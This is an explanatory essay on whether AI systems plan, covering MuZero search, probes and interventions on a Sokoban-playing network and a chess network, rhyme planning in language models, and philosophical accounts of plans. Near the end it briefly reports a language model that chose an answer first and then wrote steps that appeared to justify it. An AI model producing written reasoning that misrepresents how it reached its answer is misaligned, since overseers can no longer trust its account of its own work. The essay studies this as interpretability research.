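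Simulating only two steps can help even with a puzzle like the one in the first section, whose solution takes eleven moves, because each simulated branch ends in a value estimate that is meant to cover everything that comes later. If the value function already returns −0.32 for a board with the box in the corner, one simulated step is enough to reject the corner push. The search still compares that push with the detour, but most of the foresight comes from what the value function learned in training.

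A value function is less reliable for actions that the policy rarely takes. The researchers showed this by giving trained agents a breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. The search did not use the policy network and chose the action with the highest value. In Sokoban, with five simulations, enough to try each of the five actions once, the agent did much worse than with no search. Performance collapsed in the same way when the search used the real game instead of the learned model, so the value estimates must have caused the problem.

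A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose one action is good and its value is estimated correctly, but each of the four bad actions has a 10% chance of being overestimated enough to look better. The chance that at least one bad action looks better is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The chance of choosing correctly eleven times in a row is about 1%.

### Searching for longer than in training

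Schrittwieser and colleagues let the trained MuZero search for up to 10 seconds a move in Go, although its searches in training took about 0.1 seconds. Longer searches made it stronger, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. Neither program could have improved with more search time if its policy network alone had determined its moves.

In Atari games, more search improved play only slightly, and the gains levelled off near 100 simulations. The agent still played well with a single simulation, when it just follows its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues concluded that the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

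They suggested that search helps less in Atari because the learned model is less accurate there. Hamrick and colleagues' results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When they let trained agents search with the real simulator, even 625 simulations per move raised the median score by only about 2 points, while the same number with the learned model lowered it by 4.7 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception. Its score more than doubled with the simulator, but the simulator also gave the agent hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

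Search made more difference during training. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with a model-free one, keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Agents trained with only six simulations per move, too few to try all eight actions, still learned to play effectively, though more simulations helped considerably.

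### What the model predicts for unfamiliar actions

A search can compare alternatives properly only if the model predicts all of them reasonably well. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this with 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They took a sequence of h actions and compared the rewards r that it brought in the real environment with the rewards u that the model predicted:

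error = | Σₖ₌₀ʰ⁻¹ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ₌₀ʰ⁻¹ γᵏuₖ |

For the agents' usual behaviour, the error was close to zero over short sequences. It grew as the sequences approached 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 steps in Breakout, although training had covered sequences of these lengths.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of a fixed length, including sequences the agents would almost never choose. They used sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole, where the cart can go left or right (2⁸ = 256 sequences), and sequences of four in the other two environments. In all three, the less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search with such a model may miss a better policy because the model does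 not predict that the policy is better.

To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value function with random simulated play, so the search had to rely on the model alone. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. When they restored the policy prior, the search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout.

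The policy prior therefore hides the model's weakness. It saves time by directing the search to promising actions, which are also the actions the model predicts best. In Cart Pole, the model's measured errors were smaller along the paths the search followed with the prior than along those it followed without it. The Go result is compatible with this, because MuZero's long searches also used the prior. Complete MuZero, which also has a value function, did better than its policy network alone in all three environments, so the failures show how little the model can do by itself.

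MuZero therefore compares alternatives only in a limited sense. The search may never try a move with a very low prior, and if it does, the model has little training data from which to predict the result. Among moves with substantial priors, the comparison is real, because simulated results can reverse the policy network's ranking. People also compare only a few options, for example when choosing a holiday destination. But someone considering an unfamiliar country usually knows how little they know about it, whereas MuZero's model returns a single value for each move, with no indication of how familiar the move is.

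### Tests on newer world models

The experiments described so far date from 2019 to 2023 and concern one family of systems. Many of the tests from 2025 and 2026 use simulated robots. A common starting point is TD-MPC2, a 2024 system that uses a policy network to suggest movements and a learned model to improve them over the next three steps. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that TD-MPC2's policy network alone matches the planner at making a simple two-legged figure run, but falls well behind with a humanoid or a dog. *MODIP* (2026), which describes another planner of this kind, similarly found that planning helped substantially with one running task and two kitchen tasks, but little with two other movement tasks where the policy was already strong.

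Even a small amount of simulation can improve on a policy. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts with five action sequences from the policy network and adjusts each in the direction that the model predicts will increase reward. The robot then carries out the first action of the best sequence. This method significantly improved on the underlying policy across 24 tasks. It uses 15 model predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's usual planner.

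In *AMBI*, Gao, Parr and Konidaris (2026) use the methods of background planning at decision time. Before each action, their agent copies its policy and value function, trains the copies on 3,072 steps of simulated experience starting from the current situation, and acts on the retrained policy. The retrained policy outperformed the stored one across seven tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. In a further test on humanoid walking, retraining the policy without updating the value function helped very little. The better actions therefore depended on new evaluations of simulated results, as the working test for planning requires. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the agent may miss useful behaviour that its stored policy rarely tries.

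Search can also make an agent worse. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict the future only to improve its internal representation. MR.Q's scores fell in 16 of 17 tasks. The same search improved TD-MPC2 in 12 of the 17, although the two systems' models were about equally accurate. Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to overestimated values. A planner tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated, just as it tends to choose actions that look good because of errors in the model.

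To remedy this, they used the lowest of ten value estimates and made some smaller changes. On simulated humanoids with hands, MR.Q scored 0.31 without search and 0.38 with ordinary search, while the revised agent scored 0.58. On another standard set of tasks, MR.Q scored 0.84 without search and 0.65 with ordinary search, while the revised agent scored 0.81, still below MR.Q's score without search.

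Chang and colleagues also show that an unguided search can fail with a perfect model. Suppose that only one of A actions leads towards a goal at each step, and any other leads to a dead end. If the search tries m random sequences of n actions, the probability that at least one avoids every dead end is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With ten possible actions at each step, the chance that 1,000 randomly sampled sequences include the best one is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten. A long search therefore needs a way to generate good sequences, usually a trained policy in the systems described here.

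MR.Q also shows that learning a world model can help an agent that never simulates anything. Robot researchers are now trying to separate this benefit from that of simulation. They study world action models, which are robot controllers that learn to predict both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. The one in *Fast-WAM* (2026) learns from video prediction during training but does not generate a future before it acts. Later results suggest that some prediction before acting is still useful. The model in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) predicts a compact code for the coming changes and performs substantially better than Fast-WAM. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) found that robots handled new conditions less well when they did not use a predicted future, although an unfinished prediction preserved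 most of the benefit. The robot in *Bind-WAM* (2026) makes a prediction only when it is uncertain which object an instruction refers to.

Some language-model agents have a simulator but do not act on its results. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, a paper from January 2026, gave agents a simulator to consult before acting. Many rarely used it even when it would have helped, and more capable models used it less. Some followed their own reasoning when a simulation contradicted it. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

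### Planning, habit and skill

These results may mean that simulation mostly trains good habits. That reading fits MuZero on Ms. Pacman, where it keeps 92.5% of its performance without search, and it fits Dreamer even better, because Dreamer never simulates when it acts.

Relying on habit does not disqualify a system from planning altogether, since people also turn deliberation into skill. An experienced chess player may see a strong move at a glance after years of working through similar positions, and can still plan. But this does not show that the habitual moves are themselves planned. If a move came at a glance, we would say that the player knew what to do, and we would call only the moves they worked out "planned".

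Someone can also carry out a plan they made earlier, like the driver who chooses the fifth exit before reaching the roundabout. A trained policy network is not carrying out a plan that an earlier search made for the current level, which in Sokoban is usually new. Past searches have instead given it a general tendency to choose certain moves in certain kinds of position.

Whether simulation or habit produces an action depends on the task and the stage of training. In Go, MuZero wins far more games with search than without, so simulation must produce many of its winning moves. In Ms. Pacman, the trained policy network can achieve most of the score without search, although search chose the moves during training.

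The experiments with spoiled food pellets suggest changing the value of an outcome and seeing whether behaviour changes too, which is a sharper test than comparing scores on a familiar task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says decision-time planning can adapt in this way because a planner can score its simulations against a new goal immediately. To test MuZero, researchers could change the rewards, retrain only the part of the model that predicts them, and see whether the search chose differently with the policy network unchanged.

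Hamrick and colleagues ran a related test that changed the surroundings but kept the goal the same. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped only slightly. Even when searching with a perfect simulator, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the new kind of maze, so search made up for little of the experience they lacked.

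Removing the search might not remove all of the planning. In all these comparisons, the policy network counts as the source of habit because it runs no explicit simulation. But a large network performs many steps of computation before it produces an action, and some of those steps might look ahead.

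## Planning inside networks that were given no model

If a policy network can learn to look ahead by itself, checking whether a system has a planning module is not enough to determine whether it plans. A system without one might still compare routes as part of its ordinary computation.

The best-studied example is DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a Sokoban-playing agent that Guez, Mirza and colleagues built in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It is a recurrent network, so it carries an internal state from each step to the next. The state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of its neighbours. The usual version runs its three layers three times before every move, and each pass through the layers is called a tick. The designers included no rules of the game and no procedure for simulating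 moves. The agent learned from rewards alone, by model-free training.

Guez and colleagues judged planning purely by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. DRC solved 99% of new levels. Weber and colleagues' imagination-augmented agent, which simulates outcomes with a learned model, solved 84% when Guez and colleagues retrained it. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%. DRC also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, even though the board did not change while it waited.

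The success rate alone is weak evidence of planning, because a large network with no memory between steps solved 96% of the levels. The benefit from standing still is stronger evidence, but a collection of learned rules of thumb might also need several ticks to select a move.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside a DRC agent. They guessed that a planning agent would track two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will later step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will later push a box off it, if at all. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

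To look for these facts, Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each value k, a probe computes the score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, and wₖ is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns. The value with the highest score is the probe's answer. A probe with only 160 weights has little room to work out Sokoban solutions for itself. As a check, the researchers trained similar probes on the visible board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse.

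When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some paths had a gap. The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Across 1,000 levels, the decoded paths matched the agent's later moves more closely as the ticks passed.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but producing them takes no planning. Researchers therefore also intervene on a network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as expected.

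Bush and colleagues intervened by adding a probe's weights to the activity for a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the success rates in 200 levels of each type.

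| Layer changed | Agent's path | Agent's path, untrained probe | Box's path | Box's path, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes sometimes succeeded too, probably because almost any large disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. Their results varied widely between probes. The evidence is weakest for box paths in the first layer and very strong for the agent's path in the third. After a successful intervention, the decoded plan usually showed the long route as well, so the intervention seems to have worked by changing the plan rather than by disturbing only the next move.

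The researchers saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million of training. The copies whose plans the probes could read well also solved more levels when given extra time to compute.

Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different kind of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC agent playing Mini PacMan, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case because DRC's internal state has the same layout as the board, which makes a route easy for the network to store and for researchers to find.

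### How the network builds a route

Bush and colleagues watched the arrows develop from tick to tick and saw some paths grow forward from boxes and others grow backward from targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In some levels the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then shifted to a longer one that worked. These observations suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they come from selected examples and are less conclusive than the interventions.

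Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They found strong evidence of plans in another DRC agent. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. But they could not find a value attached to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in this sense.

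One of their results does suggest that the network evaluates plans. On difficult levels, the researchers tried to make it push a box in a particular wrong direction and succeeded 49% of the time. These interventions tended to fail when they would have left a box stuck, for example against a wall it later had to leave. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted any intervention that could redirect the box in at least one of the three other directions. Once they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan.

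The same agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its decoded plan was worse than average when it started to circle, and improved about 60% faster while it circled than at other times. Forcing it to stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. A version trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving often stood still instead. Training had apparently favoured delay before moves that could not be undone.

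A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. DRC has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the player will later move from there in a certain direction. When the researchers erased these channels' memory of earlier steps, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

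The network's weights extend a path one square at a time. For example, to continue a path to the right, they copy activity from a square to the one on its right. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the path and can travel back along it, erasing the whole segment. When two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon wins.

In the Sokoban position from the first section, such a network might begin with a path leading right from the box. This path would reach the corner after one square, where negative activity from the wall would weaken it. Another path would grow backward from the target, up one square and then left along the open row, until it met a path leading up from the box. The player would then walk to the square below the box to start the detour.

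These weights amount to part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push and which pushes are impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues also liken the activity along a path to a value, since it determines which path survives, but the activity does not measure the return. The network takes short routes mainly because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network therefore compares alternatives, although more crudely than MuZero does. If it compares fragments of paths on the board, it makes sense that the 2024 team did not find a separate value for each complete plan.

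The Thinker agent, developed by Stephen Chung, Ivan Anokhin and David Krueger, lies between MuZero and DRC. Like MuZero, it has an explicit, learned world model, but it has no fixed search procedure. Before each real move, Thinker takes a series of imagined actions in the model, and reinforcement learning trains it to choose both the imagined actions and the real move.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

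Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the search, so that each position was processed only once. Unlike DRC, this network had planning to imitate, because it was trained to match the visit counts of a search that used the rules of chess.

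The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activity for h4 should matter before any piece has moved there.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered position in which the winning move worked less well, copied its activity for one square, and inserted that activity into a run on the original position. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square of White's second move, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The effect for the most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

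The network also has a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Cutting the connection between those two squares would have reduced a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than cutting the component's other 4,095 connections together. A probe identified White's second move correctly 92% of the time.

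The researchers selected puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so these results do not show how often the network uses it in ordinary games. They also followed only the best line of play. The working test for planning requires comparing one line with others, and looking ahead along a single line does not involve that comparison.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, supplied some of the missing evidence with puzzles that had two promising lines. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, although the probe was much less accurate for these. The mechanism varied considerably with the type of position, and the effect was small in some kinds of puzzle.

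A network can also look ahead successfully and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network favoured after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so such failures are fairly common in positions of this kind. The researchers repeated the earlier tests on these failures and found the usual signs of look-ahead.

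Most of the lost solutions involved giving up a piece, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity to counter this preference, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. In 97% of the failures, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

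In these cases the network represented a good line of play, but a general preference for safety determined the move. A person who works out a winning sacrifice but is too nervous to play it has still planned it. The same network may follow its look-ahead in one game and override it in the next, so its output has to be tested position by position.

### Why a capable agent must contain a model

The Sokoban and chess studies each examine a particular kind of network. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals, whatever its design or training.

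The theorem assumes an environment with at least two actions and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The probabilities of what follows each action never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and always takes the same action given the same history and goal. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its permitted rate of failure.

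Anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can then work out the probability of each result of each action. If the true probability is p, the error in this estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 100 steps, and at most 0.02 if it can handle 1,000. Therefore, even a moderately reliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

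The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts and closes again each time. A researcher gives it a choice of two goals, each of which requires pressing a button and then trying the door ten times. If the robot presses the red button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses the green button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The button it presses shows which bet it has taken.

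A perfect agent takes the better bet. If k is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so the robot presses green. If k is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so it presses red. From the switch at 7, we can infer that the door opens on roughly seven attempts in ten. With 100 attempts instead of ten, we could infer the probability to within 0.01. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the error bound depends on δ.

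Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, contrary to the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The researchers also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the next step. To have the best chance of opening the door immediately, a robot only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

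The theorem does not establish that every general agent plans. Suppose engineers worked out the best action for every goal and history in advance and stored the answers in an enormous table. An agent that looked up its actions in this table would take all the right bets, and a researcher could recover the door's probability from its choices. The table would contain the information in a world model, but the agent would not predict anything when it acted. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

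The theorem doesn't apply directly to the Sokoban agent either. DRC has only one kind of goal, and some Sokoban states can't be reached from others, because a box in a corner can never return to the middle of the board. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment. Finding out whether an agent uses its model still requires evidence from inside the agent, such as the evidence from the interventions on DRC.

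### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, which seems to leave little room for planning. Rhyme is a good test, because a poet who waits until the end of a line to choose the rhyming word may find that it doesn't fit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvisation, and contrasts it with choosing the final word first and writing towards it.

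In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes for "grab it", were active before the model began writing the second line. When the researchers altered these representations, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

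The changes to the earlier words are the more important result. Hanna and Ameisen call a model's activity planning only if an internal representation causes the model both to produce a particular word later and to prepare a suitable context for that word. When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" in any case, so the representation does not cause it to prepare a context for "Austin".

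Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. Switching off the larger model's representation of the later noun made it worse at choosing "an". Strengthening this representation in cases that the models had got wrong made them do much better. A model's representation of a word it has not yet written can therefore affect the word before it, although the plan is only two words long.

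They found much less planning in rhymes. The larger Qwen models completed more than half of 985 couplets with a correct rhyme, and often represented a rhyme early, but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two results may differ partly because researchers measure planning in different ways. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme and places where inserting activity from another poem changes that rhyme. Only the second kind shows that the model uses the information.

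Even the rabbit example only partly meets the working test. The model had at least two candidate words and wrote towards one of them. It is less clear whether the model compared the lines each word would lead to or just wrote towards the word with the stronger representation.

### Written reasoning and tests of planning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them spread a search over many tokens instead of fitting it into the computation for one. A model can propose a step, write down the resulting situation, identify it as a dead end and return to an earlier point. The text serves as memory, as the recurrent state does in DRC.

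*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes how to train models on this kind of reasoning. One of its tasks is Blocksworld, in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time and never one that has another on top. The researchers generated 9,132 problems with 3 to 12 blocks and solutions of 3 to 39 actions. A program can check every action, so the training data can include mistakes and the steps that recover from them.

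The strongest language models no longer consistently fail at Blocksworld problems with more than a few blocks, as earlier models did. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight kinds of problem from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. On two of the eight kinds, all three models did at least as well as every conventional planning program in the comparison.

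These two kinds of problem involve repetitive patterns of action, which limits what the scores show about planning. Even a huge Blocksworld problem can be solved simply by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Someone who knows this routine needs care and patience but does not have to compare alternatives, although finding the shortest solution is much harder.

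*SokoBench* (2026) uses Sokoban puzzles set in corridors of different lengths, which offer few routes but require many moves. Models did very well on shorter corridors, but *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini succeeded only about 13% of the time on corridors of length 90 to 100. That paper's method, which adds more agents and a formal language for describing planning problems, raised the figure to 34%. Models may therefore fail on long corridors because they lose track of the position, not because they can't choose a route.

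When a model does solve such a problem, its written reasoning may look like planning without showing how the model chose its solution. The text might list two routes, reject one because it traps a box, and choose the other. The model may have selected that route before it wrote anything, then produced a plausible argument for it. People do this too, when they choose a holiday first and list its advantages afterwards.

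A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its research on Claude, compares the rhymes to a mathematical case in which Claude settled on the number a calculation should produce, then found steps that led to it. This is planning of a sort, since the model worked backward from a goal. But the goal was a convincing derivation, and the written steps did not cause the answer they appeared to support.

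A model's explanation of how it reached its answer is one more piece of generated text, so asking for one does not solve the problem. As Anthropic points out, even neuroscientists do not know every detail of how their own brains work. A better test is to intervene on the reasoning, as Bush and colleagues did on DRC's internal plan. In a Sokoban problem, a researcher could change the written prediction for one route from "the box gets stuck" to "the box reaches the target" and let the model continue. If it switches to that route, the written prediction affects its choice. If it keeps to its original route and never addresses the change, something other than the written prediction probably determined the choice.

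## Whether simulating and choosing is planning in the ordinary sense

Suppose an experiment shows that a system's predictions determine its choice. In the Sokoban position, the system goes round the box because it predicts that pushing the box into the corner would leave it stuck, and when researchers alter this prediction, it pushes the box into the corner. By the working test from the first section, it planned. But philosophers disagree about whether simulating and choosing is enough for planning, and some would say that a system like this has never had a plan.

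### Accounts on which simulation is enough

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, defines planning as "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment". An agent learns which states tend to follow from which actions, simulates sequences of actions offline, and calculates what each would lead to. The abstract's argument for this definition is that it explains how people behave when one choice affects which choices they will have later. By this definition, MuZero plans before every move.

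Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes the stronger claim that systems which search forward through a model can act for reasons. As Dung reports the argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, such a system represents which states follow from its actions and how valuable those states are. Given the system's goals, these facts count in favour of some actions, and the system uses them to choose. In Sokoban, one such fact is that the box can still reach the target after the detour. On Butlin's view, a system that takes the detour because it represents this fact is acting for a reason.

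Dung accepts the description but thinks it establishes only what psychologists call goal-directed control. When someone reaches for a cup, their brain may compare the predicted results of slightly different movements, using representations the person cannot inspect. We would hesitate to say the person made each adjustment for a reason. Dung suggests that acting for reasons may also require beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them, though he leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to act for reasons.

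This is a good objection to Butlin's claim about reasons, but a weaker one to the claim that such systems plan. A small child who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuit tin has planned, whether or not the child can reflect on reasons as such. Dung treats planning as a separate dimension of agency and requires only a learned sensitivity to the fact that one outcome can be useful for reaching another. That requirement seems too weak, since a model-free agent that avoids the corner because of a stored number would meet it, although the agent compares nothing when it acts.

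*Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) defines agency by the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A counterfactual model represents what would happen if the agent took an action that it may never take. MuZero has this ability, because its search tree contains many moves that it doesn't go on to make. But a system can have the ability without using it, as the language-model agents that ignored their simulators did, so the definition is better at identifying systems that could plan than systems that did.

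A system can also plan without being an agent, according to Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). Butlin considers a program that uses a model supplied by its programmers to find the best policy. He calls this planning but denies that it makes the program an agent, because the program has learned nothing. In his view, an agent must have learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to.

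### Plans as commitments

The best-known rival account is Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats a plan as something a person has after deciding. A plan consists of intentions, which differ from desires. Someone can want both to go to the theatre tonight and to stay at home, but once they intend to go, the question is settled, and they start thinking about tickets.

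Plans are also partial. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe someone who decides to pick up a book from a shop without deciding which route to take or which credit card to use. The person fills in these details later. The plan makes this easier by setting a definite problem, how to get the book, so the person needn't keep reviewing everything they could do that day. It also rules out options that conflict with it. An intention to pay for the book in cash, for example, rules out spending all their cash at lunch, though a plan merely to buy the book doesn't.

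Plans resist reconsideration, though not absolutely. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani imagines someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a Broadway musical, and then hears that a favourite artist will be playing near Washington. They might reconsider the trip for this concert, but if they did so for every event in the listings, the original decision would have achieved very little.

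Bratman and colleagues argue that people need such commitments because their time and knowledge are limited. The world may change while a person is still thinking. A plan narrows what they have to consider, and because it is partial, they don't waste effort on details that later events may upset.

### An agent that starts afresh at every step

MuZero has nothing like this. After its first move down in the Sokoban position, it doesn't retain a decision to go right next. It searches again, and if it goes right, it does so because the new search favours that move. In Bratman's sense, it has no plan to go round the box, even if its search traced the whole detour a moment earlier.

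An agent that recomputes everything at each step may behave just like one that commits to a plan. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.97 can reach a reward of 10 by either of two routes, each ten steps long, and takes the first step along one of them at random. That route now needs nine more steps, while the other needs eleven, including the step back. The discounted reward is 7.84 for carrying on and 7.37 for switching, so an agent that recomputes everything will carry on unless errors in its estimates hide the gap of nearly half a point. With poor estimates, it could walk back and forth. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms to stop one action undermining what another was meant to achieve. Both commitment and accurate recalculation can do this.

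*Plans, Planning, and Intention* uses reinforcement learning to argue against two of Bratman's claims. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. But if planning is simulation, then it is a way of deliberating, and an intention can form at the same time as the planning at the earliest. The second is that forming an intention moves a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. In a simulation, however, the agent evaluates each outcome together with the actions that lead to it, and so selects ends and means at once. Someone deciding whether to get a drink may already be considering how they would reach for it.

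Bratman's defenders could answer that the word "planning" covers both working out what to do and having a plan. The abstract defines the first, while Bratman's theory is mostly about the second. Even if people choose a holiday exactly as the abstract describes, by simulating several and comparing them, we would still need to explain why they don't choose again every morning until they leave. The abstract's evidence comes largely from experiments in which commitment matters little, because each trial lasts seconds and the next one starts afresh.

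They could also point out that people plan holidays without simulating every detail, such as which credit card to use. A supporter of the simulation account could reply that MuZero doesn't simulate the rest of a game either. Its value function estimates how things will go if it keeps choosing sensibly, which is one way to leave details open. But a value estimate doesn't record, for an agent in May, that it decided in March where to go. Other people may also depend on that decision staying settled. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman writes that plans help organise our lives "both over time and socially". Two friends who agree to meet at a station can rely on each other only if neither will reopen the question whenever something slightly better turns up.

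The abstract is more convincing about ends and means. People sometimes check fares before they decide to travel, so they don't always settle the end first. Bratman could probably concede this, because his account requires only that some questions about means remain open after the decision.

Commitment therefore seems to solve a problem that people have and some machines don't. As Cariani notes, if deliberation took no time or effort, an agent could start from scratch every time. A Go board doesn't change while MuZero searches, and nobody else's plans depend on its next move. Cariani adds that many tasks are not like this. In a conversation, for example, no amount of computation lets a speaker compare everything they could say next. But commitment is a poor test of whether any planning took place, because a chess player who rethinks the position after each of the opponent's moves is still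 planning.

### Machines that hold to their plans

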